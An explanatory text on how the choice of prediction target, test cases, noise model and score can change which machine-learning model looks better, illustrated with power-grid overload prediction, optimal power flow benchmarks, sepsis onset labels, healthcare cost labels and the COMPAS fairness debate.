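# How Machine-Learning Conclusions Change with Problem Formalisation and Small Input Noise

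## What a formalisation is and where input noise enters

Machine learning fits a model to past cases so that the model can give answers about new ones. Before anyone can judge the model, someone has to decide what it should predict, which cases to test it on, under what conditions, and how to count its mistakes. Together these choices make up a *formalisation*, which turns a question in ordinary language into a task with a numerical score. The choice of formalisation can change which of two models scores better. *Input noise* means small errors in what a model receives, such as a slightly inaccurate sensor reading, a rounded figure or a typing mistake. A model that does well on clean data may do much worse on data with such errors. Whether to test with noise, and with what noise, is also one of the choices in a formalisation.

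Many of the worked cases come from electricity grids, where *system operators* act on a model's output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the reliability standards for the continent's grids, and the 2005 wording in its *Definition of System Operator* (2010) covers an individual at a control centre who monitors and controls the electric system in real time. Here the term also covers that person's organisation and those who run a deployed AI service, such as a company deciding whether a new chatbot model is reliable enough for its customers.

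### Will this line be overloaded in the next hour?

A transmission line heats up as it carries power. If it carries too much for too long, it sags towards the ground, and the current may jump the gap (a flashover). *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) gives this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Disconnecting the line in time prevents the flashover, but the power then takes other routes and may overload those. An hour's warning is therefore useful, and people are building models to provide it. One agent described in *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), trained on 400 terabytes of simulation data, is meant to help operators predict when the grid could breach its operating limits.

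But nobody can score an answer to the control-room question until they define "overloaded". NERC wrote its *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* because the industry had "many widely varied interpretations" of the limits involved. In its example, a line can carry 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit of power) continuously, up to 900 for four hours and up to 950 for fifteen minutes. Operators compare these ratings with two flows: the one on the line now, and the one that software calculates would appear if some other part of the grid failed. They need the second because the N-1 criterion requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element.

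In one of NERC's scenarios the line is carrying 500 MVA, and a single failure elsewhere would push it to 925. Whether it is overloaded depends on the definition:

| What counts as overloaded | Comparison (MVA) | Overloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow now, above the everyday rating | 500 against 800 | No |
| Flow after one failure, above the everyday rating | 925 against 800 | Yes |
| Flow after one failure, above the highest emergency rating | 925 against 950 | No |
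| Flow after one failure, above the four-hour rating, with no workable plan to bring it down within fifteen minutes | 925 against 900 | Depends on the plan |

The last row is closest to what NERC expects of a control room. It is awkward for machine learning because the right label depends on what the operators would be able to do, and flow measurements don't contain that information. European law is similar. The definitions on EUR-Lex allow "transitory admissible overloads" for a limited period, and they classify a grid as being in an "alert state" when it is within its limits but a listed failure would leave operators without sufficient remedies.

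Research papers usually use a simpler criterion. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) treats a line as overloaded when its flow exceeds its thermal limit. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) uses a stricter threshold of 95% of the limit. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes its thresholds as illustrative and leaves the real values to system operators.

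The limit also varies with the weather. Many ratings assume fixed or seasonal conditions, but the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022) required transmission providers to use ambient-adjusted ratings for near-term service. Each of these ratings applies for at most an hour and is based on the latest air temperature forecast. So for a question about the next hour, both the flow and the limit are forecasts.

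The phrase "in the next hour" is also ambiguous. It could mean at any moment in the hour, on average over the hour, or at the end of it. A line that exceeds its limit for three minutes is overloaded on the first reading and probably not on the second. An hour is a natural choice because NERC's time horizon for real-time operations is one hour or less, but operators must also reassess the grid at least every thirty minutes, and they run a separate analysis for the next day. A model that suits one of these jobs may be useless for another.

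The choice of test hours matters because overloads are rare. In the simulated data behind *GENCO* (2026), a neural network that calculates power flows, 1,979 of 28,052,640 branches were overloaded, or 0.0071%. A model that never predicted an overload would be right about 99.993% of those branches. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a grid-control competition whose test network came with no thermal limits. The designers set limits so that some overloads would appear and a baseline could solve many of them. On the lines they chose to constrain, overloads appeared 3% of the time when the controller did nothing. The first percentage is a share of branches and the second is a share of time, but anyone who reads "accurate on overloads" needs to know which kind of test produced the claim.

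The last part of a formalisation is how heavily each kind of mistake counts. A missed overload can damage equipment or start a cascade. A false alarm may lead operators to change the output of power stations or reroute power unnecessarily, or it may only lead them to check one line more closely. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test hours have an overload. Model A warns of 18 of them and raises 60 false alarms, while model B warns of 12 and raises 5.

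- If a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, A's mistakes cost 2 × 5 + 60 = 70 and B's cost 8 × 5 + 5 = 45, so B is better.
- If a miss costs twenty times as much, A's cost 2 × 20 + 60 = 100 and B's cost 8 × 20 + 5 = 165, so A is better.

The models, the hours and the predictions are the same in both calculations.

The formalisation is the full set of choices about target, cases, test conditions and score. A choice is *defensible* if it fits the decision at hand, uses only information available at the time, and has a justification that does not depend on the result. A test that gives a five o'clock forecast the temperature measured at six fails the second condition. Choosing a cost ratio of twenty after seeing that it favours your own model fails the third. The *conclusion* is what a reader acts on, here "use A" or "use B", rather than the figures of 70 or 165 behind it. A *reversal*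 is a case in which two defensible formalisations support opposite conclusions; a change in scores alone does not count. The invented example is a reversal if the control room can only say that the cost ratio is between five and twenty.

Asking operators what they want is the simplest way to choose a formalisation, and sometimes it identifies a single right one. It will not always do so, because the industry itself held the varied interpretations that NERC set out to clear up. The current standard, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in force since April 2024, still leaves each regional coordinator to write its own method within a common framework. The standard also treats the two kinds of flow differently. Operators must always report an actual flow above a rating. They must also report a calculated flow above a rating whenever it carries a validated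 risk of instability, cascading failures and uncontrolled separation of the grid. They generally have to report other calculated flows above a rating only if they have not resolved the problem within thirty minutes. Texas RE, the body that oversees these standards in Texas, reported that the next version passed a ballot on 7 August 2026.

This is not specific to grids. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated the problem as they went along, with the question and the available data shaping each other. A study of one team, working on car loans, cannot show how common this pattern is. Their hiring example is still easy to recognise. An employer who wants "good" salespeople ends up predicting sales figures because the employer can measure them.

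*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the related term *specification* as the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. Formalisation includes specification, but it also covers how people check the result. For example, a developer can specify the task well and still test the model on data from the wrong hours.

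### Where the noise gets in

Errors can enter at three points, and they do different harm at each.

The first place noise can enter is the training inputs. A model trained on archived real readings also learns from their errors, and may come to rely less on an unreliable sensor. Simulated data contain no sensor errors unless someone adds them, and much grid research relies on simulation (*GENCO* generated 200,000 samples for one data set). A model trained only on clean simulations is not exposed to faulty readings until it is used in a control room.

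In use, operators see the grid only through telemetry or the output of a state estimator, which is software that reconciles the readings into one consistent picture. They also need load forecasts for the next hour. All of these inputs contain errors that a test on clean historical data leaves out.

The labels, the recorded right answers, are the third point, and to my mind... 

the hardest to catch. Whether an hour went into the archive as "overloaded" depends on the line's rating, and ratings can be wrong. FERC found that a rating overstates what a line can carry when the air is hotter than the rating assumes, and understates it when the air is cooler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rating of 800 MVA assumes 35 °C, and that at 40 °C the line can safely take only 770. A flow of 790 on the hotter day then enters the archive as safe. Bracy (2023), in *FAC-008*, a presentation on rating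 methods, warned that incorrect ratings could lead to fires and uncontrolled, widespread outages.

Label errors do their damage in training and testing, because the model does not receive labels when it is in use. Passi and Barocas explain that testing will not expose these errors if the same process mislabelled the training data and the test data, since the score then measures how well the model predicts the label and does not show when the model is wrong about the world. More testing on the same archive does not help, so someone has to check the labels against another source.

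Input errors differ in direction as well as size. *Random noise* is drawn without regard to the model, as when each meter is slightly off in its own direction. *Worst-case noise* is the input change of a given size that harms the model's answer most. A model may withstand thousands of random errors and still fail on one chosen change of the same size. The *margin* of an input is its distance to the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. Noise smaller than the margin cannot change the answer, whatever its direction. Larger noise may change it, depending on the direction, but random noise will often leave it unchanged.

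The margin is a property of the model and differs from the line's spare capacity. A line carrying 500 MVA against a limit of 800 MVA has 300 MVA to spare, but a badly fitted model might still switch its answer after a tiny change in one reading.

How much an input error matters depends on how the model's output is used. *Review of Learning-Assisted Power System Optimization* (2020) separates the effect of an input error on the model's output from the effect of an output error on the final decision, and notes that researchers seldom discuss the second. For example, a 10 MVA error in a predicted flow changes nothing in the control room when the flow is 600 MVA, but it might change the operator's decision at 795 MVA.

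The choice of noise can also determine which method performs best in a comparison. *Optimal adaptive control of cascading power grid failures* (2010), a study of optimisation without machine learning, reports 1,000 simulated cascades in which chance affected which lines failed. One control policy was much more robust than doing nothing. The paper stresses that its formula is only one way to describe the noise, and that a different policy could be best under another. The noise was in the grid's behaviour rather than in a model's inputs, but claims of robustness to input noise also need to specify the noise.

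### Sampling error and the Rashomon effect

Two other things can make a conclusion unstable, and people often confuse them with the choice of formalisation.

*Sampling error* is the variation that comes from running the same task on another sample. Suppose a model catches 15 of 20 overloads. If the overloads are independent, the standard error on that 75% is about ten percentage points, so another 20 could easily give 13 or 17. On a real grid, one hot afternoon can produce several overloads, so they are rarely independent and the true uncertainty is larger. More data reduces sampling error, and with 2,000 independent overloads the standard error falls to about one point. It would not settle the invented dispute between A and B, because how much a miss matters can't be determined from the data.

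The other is that many models are equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. Two models that are each wrong in 20 of 1,000 hours can give different answers in as many as 40 of them. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls training *underspecified* when it can return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently in use. Even the random numbers used at the start of training may determine which of these models a developer gets.

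The Rashomon effect involves different models on a fixed task, whereas a reversal can occur with the same models when the task changes. The two interact because models that tie on clean data may perform differently once the test includes noise. A tie is therefore a good reason to add such a test.

The subject grew out of two worries. Statisticians and psychologists were concerned about analysis choices that published papers left out. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data could make almost anything look statistically significant. The same concern lies behind multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. The other worry came from computer vision. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that an accurate image classifier could give a wrong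 answer when its input was changed too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called *adversarial examples*. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018) applied the idea to grid models, with attacks on both static and transient cases. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) addressed the reverse problem of proving that no adversarial example exists within a given range of inputs. It tested its method on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses (the nodes of a grid), and stated that, to the best of its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet systematically investigated the robustness of neural networks in power systems.

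## Choosing what to predict and which cases to test on

Before opening the data, whoever sets up a machine-learning project should write down the decision the model will serve, who must act and by when, what they can do, and what they would do without a model. In a hypothetical control room, for example, the shift engineer decides at ten minutes to each hour whether to ask a power station to cut its output. The station needs twenty minutes to respond, and without a model the engineer relies on the flow on the line and on experience.

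Even this short note narrows the choice of target. The engineer can't use a warning that comes five minutes before an overload, however accurate it is, so the target must lie at least twenty minutes after the decision.

The next step is to list candidate targets. One is whether the metered flow went over the limit later in the hour. Another is whether a simulation of the same hour, with nobody intervening, puts the flow over the limit. The control room's log offers a third, namely whether the engineer on duty asked for a cut. Each candidate then has to pass a defensibility test:

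1. Does it measure what matters for the decision?
2. Does the model get all its inputs before the decision falls, and can someone establish the right answer afterwards?
3. Would the people most likely to object accept the definition if they saw it before the results?

The metered flow does badly on the first question. If the engineer acted in time, the line stayed within its limit and the archive shows a safe hour, so a model trained on those labels learns that the conditions that alarmed the engineer are harmless. The log records what engineers did, so its labels vary with how cautious or optimistic each shift was. The simulation avoids both problems but is only as good as the simulator. It still seems the best of the three for this decision, though the log would be a reasonable target if the aim were only to save the engineers time.

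The second question is easy to get wrong. If the archive files two load forecasts under the same hour, one issued at ten to and the other at ten past, someone may feed the model the wrong one.

The timing of the third question matters as much as its content. The owner of the power station loses revenue with every cut, and the owner of the line pays for any damage. Both will argue more honestly about what counts as an overload before they know which definition favours them. If a candidate fails any question, the team should drop it and write down why. If several pass, the team should keep them all, because choosing the one with the best score would break the rule that a justification must not depend on the result.

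### How a target changes during a project

Few teams work in this order. Passi and Barocas followed a car-loan project involving a company they call CarCorp, which sold dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

The business team defined a good lead as someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which it knew mattered for approval. It had scores for only about 10% of its leads. These were ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores without the person's consent. The business analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a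 person's chances of approval, so the team changed the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

Many of the records fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the threshold. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip on them, and the company halted the project about two months later.

Each step was reasonable on its own, but the credit score ended up standing in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get a loan, which stood in for quality. Nobody seems to have compared the final target with the original aim. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another and didn't mention the dealers' satisfaction.

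The two main versions would also have treated applicants differently. Matching gives almost everyone a chance with some dealer, while the threshold discards everyone below 500. But matching also repeats the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas the threshold might connect people with dealers who had previously passed them over. Passi and Barocas do not think either is clearly better, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. They saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same organisation.

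### Cost as a label for illness, and three dates for sepsis

A model can predict its target very well even when the target is a poor measure of what matters. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost. Cost is a convenient label because insurers record it for everyone and sick people tend to cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost.

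The team then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group (the top 3%) when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The paper's better-known figures come from a different calculation, in which the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it until the gap in health closed. That calculation estimates the size of the disparity, not the effect of changing the label.

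Testing the model against cost would not have exposed the problem, because the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Cost was the wrong label for deciding who needed care, though an insurer could easily defend using it to set next year's budget.

Sepsis is a harder case because several labels are defensible. Under the 2016 consensus definition, Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. To find such patients in hospital records, researchers look for signs that doctors suspected an infection (antibiotics and laboratory cultures) together with a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score. These criteria don't specify when the sepsis began. Researchers could date the onset from when doctors suspected infection, from when the score rose, or from whichever came first, and a doctor might reasonably want early warning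 of any of them.

In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods* (2024), Samuel Cohen and colleagues compared three interpretations of sepsis onset time using MIMIC-III, a public archive of intensive-care records. The number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on the interpretation. With the interpretation fixed, the best method gained 1–5% in AUROC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who don't. Changing the interpretation shifted AUROC by 0–6%.

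That can mislead anyone who compares two papers that date the onset of sepsis differently, even though it is not a reversal. A new model could appear to beat an older one by 4% only because its label is easier to predict, even if neither paper contains an error.

### Optimal power flow, exact and linearised

Power grids offer a case in which the better training method depends on the version of the task. *Optimal power flow* is the calculation that finds the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand without breaking any of the grid's limits. Its inputs are the demands at each bus, and its answer is how much each generator should produce. The exact version, called AC after alternating current, requires the following balance at every bus $i$:

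$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij})$$

The left side is generation minus demand. The right side is the power flowing out to other buses, which depends on the voltages $V$, the differences in voltage angle $\theta_{ij}$, and the electrical properties of the lines, $G$ and $B$. A similar equation covers reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy. The equations are nonlinear, and solving them for a large grid can be slow.

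The linearised version is known as DC, although it describes the same alternating-current grid. It sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores the resistance of the lines and treats the angles as small enough for the sine to equal the angle:

$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=\sum_j B_{ij}(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators often fall back on the DC formulation when the AC formulation takes too long to solve. Both are defensible prediction targets for deciding how much power each station should generate. DC is unsuitable for any decision about voltage because its solutions contain no voltages to predict.

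Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the solvers for both versions. The plain network learns only to bring its answers close to the solver's. A second network is trained the same way but is also penalised for breaking the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that describe an optimal solution. One of them requires that a limit the solution does not reach have no effect on the cost. The penalty is meant to help the network learn some of the problem's structure as well as the examples.

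On a test grid of 118 buses, with 35,000 training examples, the extra conditions reduced accuracy in the AC version of the problem and improved it in the DC version. Errors are average differences in generator output, as a percentage of average output. In AC, the KKT network had an error of 0.306%, against 0.216% without the conditions, and took 54 times as long to train (6,052 seconds against 112). In DC, its error was about 22% lower (0.253% against 0.324%), and it took eight times as long to train (316 seconds against 40).

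How firm it is depends on the amount of training data. These are the errors that Liu and colleagues report for the same grid:

| Training examples | DC, plain | DC, KKT | AC, plain | AC, KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.790% | 1.378% | 1.286% | 2.443% |
| 5,000 | 1.014% | 1.321% | 0.535% | 1.404% |
| 12,000 | 0.725% | 0.979% | 0.287% | 0.594% |
| 20,000 | 0.457% | 0.139% | 0.217% | 0.479% |
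| 30,000 | 0.293% | 0.149% | 0.173% | 0.403% |
| 35,000 | 0.324% | 0.253% | 0.216% | 0.306% |

The AC result holds at every training-set size. In DC, the KKT network has a lower error than the plain network with 1,000 examples, a higher error with 5,000 and 12,000, and a lower error again from 20,000. Its error rises by 0.104 points between 30,000 and 35,000 examples, which is more than its lead over the plain network at 35,000. Because there is only one result for each size, this makes the 22% figure uncertain. The larger leads at 20,000 and 30,000 are better evidence that the KKT conditions help in DC when data are plentiful.

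In the benchmark's main comparison, which used 10,000 training examples, the plain network performed better on the 118-bus grid in both versions. The reversal does appear on the 30-bus and 300-bus grids, although the AC gap on the 300-bus grid is small (3.995% against 4.150%). Someone who looked only at the 118-bus results from this comparison would conclude that the conditions never help.

One possible reason for the AC result is that the KKT network has more to learn. It has to predict reactive power, the voltage at every bus and a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, while the plain network predicts only the generator settings that count towards the score. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They say their results describe particular implementations under a common training protocol and might change with more tuning of each method.

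The two error figures should not be compared either. The DC network's 0.253% measures its distance from the DC solver's answer, which is itself an approximation. The DC network could be closer to its target than the AC network is to its own and still give a dispatch that suits the real grid less well.

### Predicting a number or a category

Many targets can be predicted as either a number or a category. A model might predict the flow on a power line in MVA (regression) or only whether the line will be overloaded (classification). Clark (2023), in *Target Variable Engineering*, compared the two approaches on 30 targets from Airbnb, Kickstarter and Yelp, such as the price of a listing or the number of reviews. For each target, she trained some models to predict the number and others to predict whether it was above the average.

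Regression needed far more tuning than classification. Clark tried up to 400 combinations of settings for each model and measured progress towards that model's best score. Classification got 90% of the way almost at once, usually with the default settings, while regression took 48 trials on average. Regression also depended more on the amount of data. With 1,000 training examples, it reached 39% of its best performance, against 59% for classification.

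This affects how far a reader can trust a comparison between methods. Two teams comparing regression models may well disagree about which is better if one tunes them for an afternoon and the other for a week, but they are more likely to agree if they compare classifiers. However, Clark assumes that regression and classification would serve the decision equally well, and leaves differences in the outcome to future work. She also set her cut-off at the average for convenience, whereas a control room has to base its cut-off on the line's rating.

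A power line's rating may change every hour with the air temperature. An engineer can compare a predicted flow of 790 MVA with whatever rating applies, but a model trained only to predict whether the flow will exceed 800 MVA can't be used to check it against a rating of 770. For a line with changing ratings, predicting the flow itself is probably worth the extra tuning.

Developers can also use classification to predict a number. They divide the number's range into bins, train a neural network to choose among the bins, and then average the bins' midpoints, weighted by the network's probabilities. The user still receives a number, so the question stays the same even though the training task has changed. According to *Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2023), this often works better than training on the number directly, in tasks from colouring images to estimating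 people's ages.

Stewart and colleagues' explanation applies to small networks that build a curve out of straight pieces. If the data form a V, a network trained on the numbers needs bends only at the point of the V and at the two ends, while a network trained on bins needs a bend wherever neighbouring points fall into different bins. They suggest that training may have more difficulty finding the solution with fewer bends. They proved the difference in bends for two-layer networks with a single input, but the link to training difficulty comes only from experiments. Deeper networks did not have the problem on their test data, so this can be only part of the reason.

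### How far the test cases should be from the training cases

After fixing the target, researchers must choose which cases to hold back for testing, and they usually do so at random. Ecologists who map forests have argued about whether random selection is sound.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Pierre Ploton and colleagues used an inventory of 11.8 million trees to train a model that predicts forest mass in central Africa from satellite images and environmental data. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in forest mass when they chose test sites at random, but it explained almost none when they kept the test sites far from the training sites.

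The difference arises because nearby forests are alike. A random split leaves most test sites close to a training site, so a model can do well by reproducing nearby values, even if it has learned nothing about how rainfall or canopy colour relates to tree mass. This doesn't work when the test sites are far from the training sites.

Alexandre Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that a map's accuracy is its average error over the whole area it covers, much of which may lie close to a sampled site. Testing only at distant sites measures the error where prediction is hardest and makes the map look worse than it is. In their own experiment, also on forest mass, random splits gave estimates closer to the true accuracy than spatial splits did. Random splits were less reliable when the sites were strongly clustered,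 but spatial splits did worse even then. Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting a separate random sample of locations across the map and testing on those.

Both sides are partly right because they measure different things. A government that wants to know how far to trust a map of a well-sampled region should follow Wadoux and colleagues, though a random split will do if the sites are spread fairly evenly. If the model will be used in a forest far from any measured site, only a test on distant sites gives much indication of how it will perform. An ecologist who wants to know whether the satellite data carry any information about forest mass needs the same kind of test. Ploton and colleagues went too far in treating the random split as a flaw in itself, and the title of Wadoux and colleagues' paper is defensible only if "map accuracy" means the average over the mapped area.

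Power grid data have the same problem over time. Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023), in *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, examined 24 hours of records from a US utility. In any half-hour, 90% of the individual loads changed by less than 8% of their daily maximum. If a developer splits such records at random, many test cases will have a near copy in the training data. A random split would be fine for testing a model that fills gaps in an archive, but a model that will be used on future data should be tested on days later than any in its training data.

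The grid also changes. On that day, Li and colleagues counted 137 changes in the status of transmission lines, 46 cases of buses splitting or merging, and more than 300 generators starting or stopping. When they tested several standard methods for detecting anomalies, those that ignored the grid's layout raised false alarms when it changed in normal ways, or gave poor results on layouts they had not seen. A method that took the layout into account avoided this. False alarms were also more common when loads varied separately, as they do in reality, than when they all rose and fell together. The records cover one day at one utility, so the counts may not be typical, but they are enough to show that a fixed layout with loads moving in step is an easy test.

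Liu and colleagues kept each grid's layout fixed and varied the loads at random around their normal level. They also tested the 118-bus models under two harder conditions without retraining them. The plain AC network's error rose from 0.306% to 1.549% when the loads varied about twice as much, and to 87% on a heavily loaded version of the grid.

The second figure reflects two changes, because the heavily loaded version alters the operating limits as well as the loads. The plain network receives only the loads, so its predictions could not account for the new limits. Only two methods kept violations of the limits low, and both ran an optimiser that had the new limits. The test is fair for an operator who plans to keep using the same network as limits change. A version with high demand and the old limits would better show how the network performs under high demand alone.

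Cases can also drop out of a test without anyone choosing to exclude them. The benchmark's AC scores cover only the cases in which a follow-up calculation of the flows reached a solution. That was every case for most methods, but only 3.3% of cases for one method on the 300-bus grid, so its reported error of 26.6% describes about 33 of 1,000 cases. A report should give the share of cases that each score covers.

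### When the best method depends on the network

The choice of test networks can decide which method performs best. Nauck, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Instability in Complex Oscillator Networks*, studied networks whose parts have to keep in step, as the generators on a power grid do. They simulated a large disturbance at a single node to find how likely the whole network was to fall back into step, then compared two ways of predicting that probability. One was a *graph neural network*, which works directly from the map of connections. The other was a set of decision trees that used measures researchers had designed by hand, such as a node's centrality and number of neighbours.

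On simulated power grids, the graph neural network did better, explaining 88% of the variation against 82% for the trees. The trees did better on networks of van der Pol oscillators, a textbook model of a system that oscillates by itself, explaining 72% against 55% for the graph neural network.

This is weaker than the reversal in optimal power flow, because the two kinds of network are different physical systems, and a grid operator has no reason to choose a method by its results on van der Pol oscillators. Results within a single kind of system are more relevant. In one experiment, Nauck and colleagues trained both methods on networks averaging six neighbours per node. The graph neural network was much more accurate on new networks of the same kind, but on networks with ten neighbours it failed while the trees remained accurate. On the simulated grids, moving from 100 nodes to 20 hurt the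 trees more. They fell from 82% to 38%, while the graph neural network fell from 88% to 72%.

Simple rules of thumb were no more consistent across grids. Nodes whose neighbours had many connections tended to be more stable in a model of the Spanish grid (a correlation of 0.45) but less stable in a synthetic model of the Texas grid (−0.52). An engineer who applied the Spanish rule to the Texas grid would therefore reinforce the wrong nodes.

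## Choosing how to score the result

A team that has settled its target and its test cases still has to turn a list of right and wrong answers into a number. For yes-or-no predictions, most scores start from counts of *true positives* (TP, here overloads the model warned of), *false positives* (FP, false alarms) and *false negatives* (FN, misses). *Precision* is the share of warnings that were right, and *recall* is the share of overloads that the model caught:

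$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

A model that warns every hour has perfect recall, and one that warns only when an overload is certain has perfect precision, so neither figure means much alone. Researchers often combine them in the *F1 score*, which is low whenever either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

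The right-hand form shows that F1 counts a miss and a false alarm equally. In the earlier control-room example, model A (18 of 20 overloads caught, 60 false alarms) has an F1 of 0.37 and model B (12 caught, 5 false alarms) has 0.65, so B scores higher even when misses do enough harm to make A the better choice. A more general version, $F_\beta$, counts each miss as $\beta^2$ false alarms. With $\beta^2=20$, A scores 0.79 and B 0.60. Plain F1 suits decisions in which the two mistakes do about equal harm, which is probably not true of overloads.

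### Equal error rates or equal predictive value

Changing the weights in a score changes the scoring method only by degree. But the two sides in the COMPAS dispute judged the tool by different criteria, which no realistic tool could have met at the same time.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation checked it in Broward County, Florida, where officials use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, then looked for a new arrest within two years:

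| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, score 5 or more | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, score 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, score 5 or more | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, score 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica compared COMPAS's error rates for Black and White defendants. The *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. The *false-negative rate* (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool missed, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants. On these figures, COMPAS looks biased against Black defendants.

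In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected the conclusion of racial bias and defended the tool on *predictive parity*, which compares the groups' *positive predictive value* (PPV). PPV, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who reoffended. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. On that criterion COMPAS treats the groups about equally, and the small difference is in the opposite direction to the bias ProPublica reported.

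Both criteria are defensible because they serve different people. A judge who sees a score of 8 needs to know how often people with that score reoffend, and whether that rate depends on race. A defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a better tool would not have ended the argument. Suppose a share $p$ of a group reoffends (its *base rate*). Out of $n$ people, $pn$ reoffend, and the tool correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pn$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

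$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500 people, so the FPR is 0.40. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 0.3, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, so the FPR is 0.17. Lowering the first group's FPR to 0.17 without changing the PPV would mean missing 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

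In Broward County, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The false-positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants, and the formula splits this ratio into three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 because the tool flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, and 0.85 because its flags were slightly more often right for Black defendants. The base rates account for much of the gap, but the threshold for flagging people matters too. Chouldechova found that a large gap remained when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, a stricter threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

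Her result concerns tools that sort people into two categories. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for tools that output a probability. They set three conditions. Scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not reoffend. They proved that a tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

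The reason fits in a few lines. Call the average score $x$ for reoffenders and $y$ for everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p=px+(1-p)y,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\,(1-x+y)=y$$

For any given $x$ and $y$, this equation has only one solution for $p$, so two groups with the same averages must also have the same base rate. If $x=0.6$ and $y=0.3$, for example, the base rate must be 43%. The exception is perfect prediction, where $x=1$ and $y=0$ and the equation holds for every $p$. The argument does not depend on how the tool produces its scores, so it also applies to a person who estimates risks.

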